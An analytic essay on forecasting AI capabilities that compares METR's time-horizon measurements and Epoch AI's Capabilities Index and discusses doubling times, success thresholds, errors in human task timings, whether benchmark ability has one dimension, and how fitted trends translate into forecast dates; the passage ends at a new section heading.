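| Published | Tasks | Doubling time | Horizon of a leading model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 7 months since 2019 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 1 h |
| January 2026 | 228 | 131 days since 2023, 89 days since 2024 | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |
| March 2026 | 228 | | Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 h (5 h 18 min to 66 h) |
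| November 2026 | Longer tasks added | 3.6 months | About a working week |

The seven-month doubling time reported in March 2025 covers models as old as GPT-2. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, GPT-2 passed 40 per cent of the very short SWAA tasks. GPT-3 passed 65 per cent of them and none of the longer tasks. The earliest points on the chart therefore come from tasks that take a person seconds or minutes. As a check, Kwa, West and colleagues left out the SWAA tasks and fitted a line only to models from 2023 onwards. The line agreed with the trend since 2019 when they extended it backwards.

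In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 73 new tasks, 15 removed and 53 revised. The number of tasks estimated to take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed humans on only five of them. With the new tasks, METR's time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, from 138 minutes to 214. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon rose 16-fold on the old tasks and 59-fold on the new ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. To explain these changes, METR says the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, so it had no exact definition of the population they were meant to represent.

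In early March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program. The program had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

By then the suite was close to saturation, the point where leading models score so near a benchmark's ceiling that it can no longer distinguish them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) does not take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, because few tasks were long enough to test it and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. The estimate's interval reached 66 hours, although no task in the suite was longer than 30. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

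METR responded to this problem with its November update, though the title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the new tasks would, by METR's estimate, take people much longer than the old ones, and that some are less clearly defined and depend on judgement. Faisal reported a new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That lies between the two figures that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for its two starting dates, so it is consistent with the faster recent pace but does not by itself show a further speed-up. The gap between 3.6 months and the original seven reflects both faster progress and the change of tasks, and nobody has fully separated the two.

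### The choice of a 50 per cent success rate

Epoch AI's *Where's my ten-minute AGI?* objects that a 50 per cent success rate is too low for many real tasks, which need at least 95 per cent. When it was published, the best models had 50 per cent horizons of about an hour. The horizon dropped to 15 minutes at 80 per cent and, on a naive reading of the curve, to less than a minute at 99 per cent. Kwa largely agrees. He writes that some work needs a success rate above 98 per cent to be worth automating, and that METR's 50 per cent figure does not mean that people can delegate every shorter task to AI.

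METR argues in its defence that the trend hardly depends on the success rate. This follows from the formula if β is the same for every model, because the horizon at any success rate is then a fixed fraction of the 50 per cent horizon. Both horizons grow at the same pace, and a stricter success rate only delays the date when models reach a given task length. On GPT-5's curve, the 50 per cent horizon is 5.5 times as long as the 80 per cent horizon, a gap of 2.5 doublings. Requiring 80 per cent success would therefore add a delay of about 17 months if horizons double every seven months, or nine months if they double every 3.6 months. Requiring 99 per cent would add almost five years on the slower trend and about two and a half on the faster one.

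Some evidence supports a shared β. METR's Barry fitted curves without one family of tasks and then predicted the results on it. Curves with one slope for all models predicted better than curves with a separate slope for each. But this does not test whether the slope holds near 99 per cent, where the data are thinnest. Even the 80 per cent figures are disputed. Barry found that reasonable alternative curves could double them for recent models, and Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that they are wrong by a factor of ten. Kwa describes the 80 per cent horizon as something of an afterthought, included as a robustness check. The 50 and 80 per cent horizons come from the same curve, so better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80 per cent horizon.

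Another reply is that humans also fail more often on longer tasks. Among the people METR timed, success fell from nearly 100 per cent on four-second tasks to about 50 per cent on one-hour tasks. A machine that matched those people at every task length would therefore have a 50 per cent horizon of only one hour. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead compares models with human success rates at each length, and concludes that METR's fixed rates probably understate the pace of progress. It acknowledges that horizons calculated this way, including the one in its title (more than 800,000 years), are very sensitive to the human data. Using a stronger human baseline moved the date of parity with humans from early to late 2026.

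However, the human failures are weak evidence about human ability. Epoch AI notes that some contractors lacked the right expertise, got bored or gave up, and that METR's pay scheme rewarded quick guesses and early exits. An engineer with a week to finish a job and a colleague to ask will fail much less often. A fixed success rate is easier to interpret than a comparison with these contractors, as long as the reader remembers how low the rate is.

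### Whether human time measures difficulty

A task can be long for a person and easy for a machine. Computers have long been able to do multiplications that would take a person hours, and language models can search in moments through texts that would take a person days to read. Epoch AI repeats an example from its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, who estimated that if METR had used chess as its set of tasks, its method would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, though his conversion from chess ratings to hours was speculative. A day-long horizon in chess would not have shown that those computers could do a day of office work.

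Some tasks that people can do quickly are hard for machines. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, gives simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as examples, and concludes that the time tasks take people cannot explain all improvements in AI. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* describes models that predict the structure of proteins and beat the best players at many games, yet struggle to use a cursor, and argues that no science of intelligence yet explains this unevenness. Without such a theory, there is no general reason to expect two tasks that each take a person an hour to be equally hard for a machine.

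For METR's chart to work, the time a task takes humans has to predict which of METR's tasks a model will fail, and on the whole it does. That time does not have to measure difficulty on tasks outside METR's set. Ord also takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

The most detailed test is Fithian's re-analysis of October 2026, which found the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI strong across the suite but very uneven within it. METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian replaces this straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the AI models, and estimates each task's difficulty for AI along with each model's ability. This approach comes from item response theory, a statistical method that places test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty on one scale.

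The fitted curve is close to straight below 2 minutes and above 30, but nearly flat in between, so a half-hour task in the suite is barely harder for a model than a two-minute one. The flexible curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's on all twelve measures that Fithian used, although the confidence intervals for most individual models were wide. The improvement came largely from six models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons METR had put between 2 and 15 minutes.

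Fithian does not challenge the exponential trend, and one result partly supports METR's numbers. The re-analysis also gives each model an ability score without reference to minutes. After rescaling, those scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Fithian's own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on this suite even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. The date in a forecast usually depends on those labels, though, because forecasters ask when models will be able to do a month of work, not when they will reach a certain ability score.

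Today's frontier models are far above the flat stretch, but another could lie ahead. Fithian's data stop at 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond that. If week-long and month-long tasks were about equally hard for models, a small improvement in ability would move the horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty instead rose unusually steeply, the horizon would stall while ability kept growing.

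### Errors in the human times

Even if human time is the right scale, METR's measurements of it are rough. METR's Barry estimated that 80 per cent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of the expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors bias the top of the range upwards, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high. A model that passes them gets credit for more human work than it did. Barry's rough correction lowers the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though he could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

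METR leaves failed human attempts out of its average, which shortens the horizons. If a person gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that. In a robustness check of November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that counting such failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Kwa excludes them because, he says, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. He also concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors, so using their times would shorten every horizon.

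ErnestScribbler found that errors like these change the horizons much more than they change the doubling time. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too. On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the whole line up without changing its slope.

An error in the human times that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. Suppose the horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours over 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but double the true time for 16-hour tasks, the horizon really rose to 8 hours, which is three doublings, or one every five months or more. This kind of error is possible because METR relied on estimates for 26 of its 31 longest tasks. Kwa reports a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that such an error could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated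 in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which can't be checked with the public data. So the robustness of the doubling time is good evidence against random errors in the human times, but weaker evidence against a systematic error in the times for long tasks.

The small number of tasks adds further uncertainty, and Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger problem than any choice of curve. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* objected in December 2025 that only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one and four hours, the range in which that year's leading models were competing, so a developer whose model happened to be good at a few of them could appear to be far ahead. When Barry later removed the 15 per cent or so of tasks whose contents are public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to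 just over 7, almost entirely because this excluded its high scores on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry judged the scores legitimate and attributed the drop to the small sample.

One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* replied that many different curves through the same results still produce an exponential trend. This is a fair defence of the long-run slope, which spans task lengths that differ by a factor of about 10,000, but not of comparisons between two models released a few months apart. Kwa himself says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best.

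### Horizons in other domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to subjects other than software and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, which Kwa attributes partly to poor perception. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

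A gap of 40 to 100 times equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both horizons doubled every seven months, screen-based work would reach any given task length three to four years after software. If both doubled every 3.6 months, the delay would be about two years or less. A single date for "week-long tasks" therefore leaves out differences of years between kinds of work, even if every kind improves at the same pace.

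Independent attempts to repeat METR's result have found a similar slope. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. That is near the 131 days, or 4.3 months, that METR found for models since 2023. The levels are several times higher:

| Model | METR's software tasks | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
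| GPT-4 (2023 versions) | about 3.5 min | about 24 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 14 h 30 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 37 h 42 min |

However, these human times are estimates. *WeirdML Time Horizons* lacked the budget to pay people to attempt the problems, so it used language models' predictions of how long a median human AI researcher would take. If the models consistently overestimate human times by the same factor, the time horizons will be too long by that factor, but the slope of the trend will still be correct.

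Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, raises a similar objection to METR's comparison across domains. Witkin argues that agreement between the trends proves little, because the other benchmarks also use artificial tasks and many guessed human times, and the leading developers train their models hard for all of them. The same faults could produce the same slope everywhere. This weakens the case for one general rate of progress, though shared faults would not by themselves explain why screen-based tasks came out so much lower than mathematics.

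The method doesn't work in some domains, because the time a task takes a human barely predicts whether a model will succeed. Fithian reports that METR found only a weak correlation in tasks about understanding videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI found something similar with SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes an engineer, but it did not correlate with the model's success rate, and Kwa writes that he still does not know why. If a model is about as likely to pass a ten-minute task as a ten-hour one, its fitted curve is nearly flat, and a slight change in its scores can move the 50 per cent point by hours or days.

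## One index from many benchmarks, and whether ability has one dimension

A capability index does not depend on how long tasks take people, so it can include benchmarks on which nobody has timed them. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes and regularly updates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original method. Epoch AI points out that the method is cheap because it combines existing scores and needs no new tests.

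A single benchmark cannot distinguish between models that saturate it, or between models that are too weak for it. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. A chart that runs from GPT-2 to today's models therefore has to combine several benchmarks, and few models have been tested on the same ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for their 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth.

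### How the index joins benchmarks

The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, which is the same on every benchmark. D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope, and both are the same for every model. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50 per cent. The formula comes from item response theory, which Fithian applied to METR's tasks. Educational testers developed the theory to compare students who had sat different exams.

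For example, two benchmarks might both have a slope of 2, with a difficulty of 0 for the easy one and 2 for the hard one. The same rise in a model's ability, from 1 to 2, would then raise its score by 10 points on the easy benchmark (from 88 to 98 per cent) and by 38 points on the hard one (from 12 to 50 per cent).

Models tested on both benchmarks make it possible to compare models tested on only one. Suppose model X was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 88 per cent, which puts its ability at 1. Model Y scored 98 per cent on the easy benchmark, which puts its ability at 2. It also scored 50 per cent on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2 as well. Model Z was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 88 per cent, which puts its ability at 3. Z is therefore two units above X, even though they have no benchmark in common.

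This example takes the slopes as known, but the actual fit has to estimate them too. That requires several models tested on both benchmarks, preferably with middling scores. On a benchmark with slope 2, one percentage point corresponds to 0.02 units of ability near a score of 50 per cent, but to about a quarter of a unit near 98 per cent. An error of one point in Y's score on the easy benchmark would therefore shift Z by about a quarter of a unit as well. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now includes only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent.

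Epoch AI uses Bayesian statistics to estimate all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, which gives a range of plausible values for each. The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It uses no release dates, compute figures or developers' names, so the rise of the index over time is a pattern in the scores, as is the growth of METR's horizons.

Item response theory usually works with single questions, but many developers publish only total scores, so the index treats each benchmark as one item. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight without adding any information. They also think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well yet.

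### Current scores and slopes

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index includes 41 benchmarks. The table gives some of the scores Epoch AI had calculated by 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
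| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

Newer models have scored higher. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By November 2026, their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, held the top two places.

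The intervals describe each model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which Epoch AI fixes at 130 and 150. They are often too wide to rank models with similar scores. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, for example, are less than a point apart, and each has an interval about six points wide. New results also change old scores, because they change the whole fit. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, scored 161 in the September data and 162 in Lee's comparison.

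Benchmarks differ in slope as well as difficulty. WeirdML, the collection of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

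At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, the leading models would go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI in about 11 months and on WeirdML in about two and a half years. Progress would look like a sudden breakthrough to someone who followed only ARC-AGI and gradual to someone who followed only WeirdML, even though the index rose at the same pace throughout.

### What a point on the index measures

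The index's zero and the size of its unit are conventions. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because only the difference C − D matters. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI later set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one original unit equals about 24 of today's points. GPT-4's original score converts to 125, close to its current 126.

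Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but the ratio between two temperature differences is the same in both. Likewise, a gain of 20 points on Epoch AI's index is twice a gain of 10, and it would still be twice as large if Epoch AI picked a different zero and unit.

The logistic shape of the curve is a more consequential choice. Suppose we replace every ability C with U = 2^C and every difficulty D with V = 2^D. The formula becomes

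score = 1 / (1 + (V/U)^(a/ln 2))

and predicts exactly the same scores. The table shows a model series whose ability C rises by one unit a year, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2.

| Year | Ability as C | Ability as 2^C | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 98% |

Ability grows linearly in the second column and exponentially in the third. Both descriptions predict the last column, so no benchmark result can be evidence for one over the other.

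METR's formula for the time horizon, 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), already has the stretched form, with the horizon h as the ability and the human time t as the difficulty, and the logarithm of h corresponds to C. The straight line on Epoch AI's chart and the exponential growth of METR's horizons may therefore describe much the same progress. Ho and colleagues checked this on models that had both an index score and a time horizon. They fitted the formula horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58) to about 60 per cent of the models and used the rest for validation. They report that the index accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Under this formula, their frontier trend of 0.55 original units a year means that horizons grow 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months.

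METR measures horizons in minutes of human work, a unit that is independent of the fit, whereas the index has no such unit. The exponential growth in METR's horizons is therefore not just a result of how the scale was chosen. But a task that takes a person twice as long may not require twice the ability.

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This is true of the odds of success if every benchmark has a logistic curve, as the index assumes. Ten points then multiply a model's odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI, wherever the model starts. But equal proportional changes in odds need not be equal changes in ability. A student who goes from 50 to 67 per cent on a mathematics exam has doubled the odds of a right answer but does not necessarily know twice as much mathematics.

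The choice of scale doesn't affect forecasts of benchmark scores, provided that the fitted curve is converted along with the points. A linear trend in C and the matching exponential trend in 2^C give the same score for year five. The scale does matter for claims that AI has become "twice as capable", or that ability has grown faster since 2024. A different scale that keeps the models in the same order can turn steady progress into acceleration, or the reverse. A sharp bend in the trend is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual one, because a scale that removed it would need its own sharp bend at exactly the same level of ability.

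### Evidence for one dimension

The formula also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say this is false, but they adopted the assumption to see how well the simplest version would work.

Psychologists have long debated the same question about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain it. Principal component analysis is a common way to look for such a factor. Each model is a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark, and the first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. If all the scores rise and fall together, the points lie close to a line, and this direction accounts for most of the variance.

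Language models show a strong pattern of this kind. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that the first principal component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variance in a set of standard benchmarks, and the first three for about 97 per cent. They interpreted the first as general capability and the other two as emphasising reasoning and programming. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 language models on 12 tests and also found a strong general factor, along with a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in a varied set of tests.

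Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a similar analysis in 2025 on essentially the same data as the index. Ho and colleagues report that he found two components that explained most of the variance. The first was roughly what the index measures. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

The index also reproduces most individual scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues compared their formula's predicted scores with the actual ones and found an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The index fits METR's horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data.

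### Correlation without a common ability

A strong first component can appear even if no common ability exists, because the data mix models from different years. Suppose a model's coding skill and biology skill each equal the same trend for its year plus a separate, independent random part. If the trend has a variance of 9 between years and each random part has a variance of 1 within a year, each skill has a total variance of 10, of which 9 is shared. The correlation between the two skills across all the models is then 0.9. Among models from the same year the correlation is zero, so a model that is unusually good at coding for its year is no more likely than the others to be good at biology.

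Similarly, children's shoe sizes and reading scores correlate strongly across a whole primary school, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but they correlate much less within one class.

If k skills have equal variance and every pair correlates at r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. For ten skills with r = 0.9, that is 91 per cent. Within a single year, where r = 0, it is 10 per cent, the lowest possible figure. The 80 per cent that Ruan and his co-authors found is therefore not enough by itself to establish a common ability. Differences in model size could have the same effect as differences in release year, and Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters tended to score higher on the general factor.

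The same problem affects the comparison with people. Psychologists usually compare people of similar ages, and a sample that mixed five-year-olds with adults would show a much stronger general factor. The problem also weakens the evidence from METR's time horizons, since both the horizons and the index rise with release date.

A shared trend may be enough for a forecaster. If coding and biology keep improving together, progress in one will predict progress in the other, whatever the cause. But the trend may be shared only because developers have been improving everything at once. In that case, if they start to concentrate on coding, progress in coding will no longer predict progress in biology.

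Even a correlation among models of the same age and size would have more than one possible explanation. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson objected to Spearman that tests can correlate without a general factor if each draws on many small, independent abilities and the tests share some of them. Suppose there are 1,000 such abilities, all equally important, and each test uses a random 500. Any two tests will share about 250, so they will correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. The first component of ten such tests would account for about 55 per cent of the variance, even though no general ability exists.

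For a language model, the small abilities might be the facts and techniques it learns from its training text. A larger model trained on more text would learn more of them, and its scores would rise on almost every benchmark. Spearman's and Thomson's explanations can account for the same correlations, so factor analysis cannot show which is right. But if one ability drives all the scores, as Spearman proposed, a model with a higher index should also do better on a new kind of task, whereas on Thomson's account it should do better only to the extent that the task draws on the same small abilities as the old benchmarks.

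### Different profiles behind one index

If ability had only one dimension, a model that beats another on one benchmark should beat it on all of them, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues found exceptions that differed by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its index predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things.

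Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability using only the benchmarks in that domain (*Domain-specific ECI*). Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. GPT-6 Astra is two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index but three points behind in software engineering. At 14 points a year, three points is about two and a half months of progress, and the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two domain scores is about five months. Among leading models, on the kinds of task these benchmarks cover, such differences are small compared with the progress of the past three years.

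But these domain indices cannot show whether AI has improved faster in one subject than in another over the long run. Epoch AI scales each index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Even if AI had improved twice as much in mathematics as in software engineering between those two models, both indices would show a gain of 20 points.

A single axis works much worse when it includes people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. Giving a person and a model one value of C each can't reproduce both results, because whichever has the higher C should do better on both tests.

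*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore gives each model four abilities and includes nine levels of human test-taker, from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark has its own weight for each ability. The four axes roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks done as an agent, and older question-and-answer tests. In late August 2026 the leading models were above every human level in scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles they were probably above average people but below experts. Their position on the older question-and-answer axis was unclear because nobody had run its main benchmarks on current frontier models.

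The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis, by a margin about 30 times its stated uncertainty. However, the data included people and the puzzles that people find easy, so this is weaker evidence that models alone need four axes. The axes are also uncertain. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs gave different axes until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four out of ten runs placed the human levels differently, and in those runs the leading models were still below average people on the puzzles.

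The four-axis version adds up the weighted abilities, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Suppose a task uses two abilities, and a model is 3 units above the required level on one and 3 units below it on the other. If the abilities are added, the surplus and shortfall cancel out and the predicted success rate is 50 per cent. If the task needs both abilities at once, the success rate is 95 per cent times 5 per cent, or about 5 per cent. The researchers tried a version in which abilities multiply, but the fit did not converge. Many jobs probably need several abilities at once to some degree. A programmer who writes excellent code but misunderstands every request will not finish much work, and a model with a similar weakness could still have a high index.

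### Inferences from a dominant factor

A general factor that explains most of the variance is useful for estimating missing scores. If it explains 80 per cent of the variance on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, predictions are typically off by 20 × √0.2, or about 9 points. That is accurate enough to tell a typical 2023 model from a typical 2026 one, but often not accurate enough to choose between two rivals released in the same month. The factor also justifies drawing one long trend through benchmarks that each stay useful for only a year or two, and expecting the next frontier model to improve on most benchmarks like those in the index.

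The common factor does not show that training a model in one skill will improve its others. It describes how past models differed, and those differences came from many changes at once, such as more compute, better training text and new methods. Changing only a model's mathematics training and then measuring its other skills would give much better evidence.

The factor also cannot support a forecast about abilities that the benchmarks barely cover. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to calculate its cybersecurity index because its general pool has almost no tests of cybersecurity. It also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Ho and colleagues say their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

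That selection can affect the slope of the index as well as its level. Suppose ability in mathematics rises by 20 points a year and ability in everything else by 5. An index that weights them equally rises by 12.5 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight of mathematics to three quarters, the index rises by about 16 points a year, although neither ability is improving faster. Benchmark designers have a reason to write tests in the subjects where models are improving quickly, since older tests in those subjects soon stop distinguishing between the best models.

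A high position on the index also does not mean that a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and that none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### General intelligence as learning or as breadth

Some researchers reject the idea that benchmark scores measure intelligence, however well the scores correlate with one another. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience, rather than how skilled it already is. If one student reaches 80 per cent on an exam after ten hours of study and another after ten thousand, they are equally skilled, but the first is the better learner.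 The index would give two such models the same position, because it contains no information about how much training each needed.

This doesn't matter for some forecasts. An employer who wants a program written can use a skilled model regardless of how many examples it learned from. Learning efficiency matters more for work that changes quickly or has little training data, where a developer cannot easily collect more examples.

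Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test this kind of learning, and each puzzle gives a few examples of a new rule. ARC-AGI has a steep slope on Epoch AI's index, so among AI models a high general score goes with a high score on the puzzles. The formula predicts a score of about 97 per cent for a model with an index score of 162. Perhaps models have become more efficient learners as their other abilities improved. Developers could also have trained them on similar puzzles, in which case the score would reflect acquired skill. The index cannot separate these two explanations.

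Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) focus on breadth in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they test ten domains, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory. The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading psychological account of how human abilities are organised, and each counts for 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

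The total is still one number with arbitrary weights and, like the index, it can hide a missing ability. A system with full marks in nine of the ten domains but no ability to form long-term memories would score 90 per cent, even though it would forget each day's work by the next day. The ten separate scores are more useful to a forecaster than the total because they show which abilities are missing.

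Factor analysis of model scores could not have found the gap in long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. The method analyses differences between models. If every model lacks an ability, their scores on it don't vary, so it contributes nothing to any component, even one that explains nearly all the variance in the tests that models do take.

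## From a fitted curve to a date

If a metric is h today and doubles every d months, it will reach a target R in d × log₂(R/h) months. This holds only if d stays constant, and most disputes over dates are about whether it will.

### A worked example

In spring 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 16 hours of human work. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a model will reach 2,000 hours, roughly a person's working year. That is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or just under seven doublings. METR's 95 per cent interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the table also gives the wait if the starting point is at either end of that range.

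| Doubling time | From 8.5 hours | From 16 hours | From 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | 55 months | 49 months | 36 months |
| 4.3 months (trend since 2023) | 34 months | 30 months | 22 months |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 28 months | 25 months | 19 months |

From a starting point of 16 hours in April 2026, the three doubling times give dates of May 2030, October 2028 and May 2028. The interval on the starting point covers a factor of 6.5, or 2.7 doublings, which take 19 months on the slowest trend and 10 on the fastest. With both uncertainties combined, the date could fall anywhere between November 2027 and November 2030, even if the growth is exactly exponential.

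More long tasks would narrow the interval. When METR added long tasks in January 2026, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, a reduction of almost one doubling.

An error in the starting point moves every forecast date by the same amount, but an error in the doubling time moves later dates more. If horizons double every 5 months and the forecaster used 4.3, the date for a 32-hour horizon will be three weeks too early and the date for a 2,000-hour horizon five months too early.

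The choice of target can matter even more. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.6 doublings short of a year of work. Using the same data, someone who thinks month-long tasks are enough to transform an industry will forecast a date 13 to 25 months earlier than someone who thinks year-long tasks are needed.

By November 2026, METR's measurements had reached 40 hours, or one working week. Restarting the calculation from that point gives dates within about three months of the original ones. This is a weak check, because METR had changed its tasks in between.

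### Different curves through the same points

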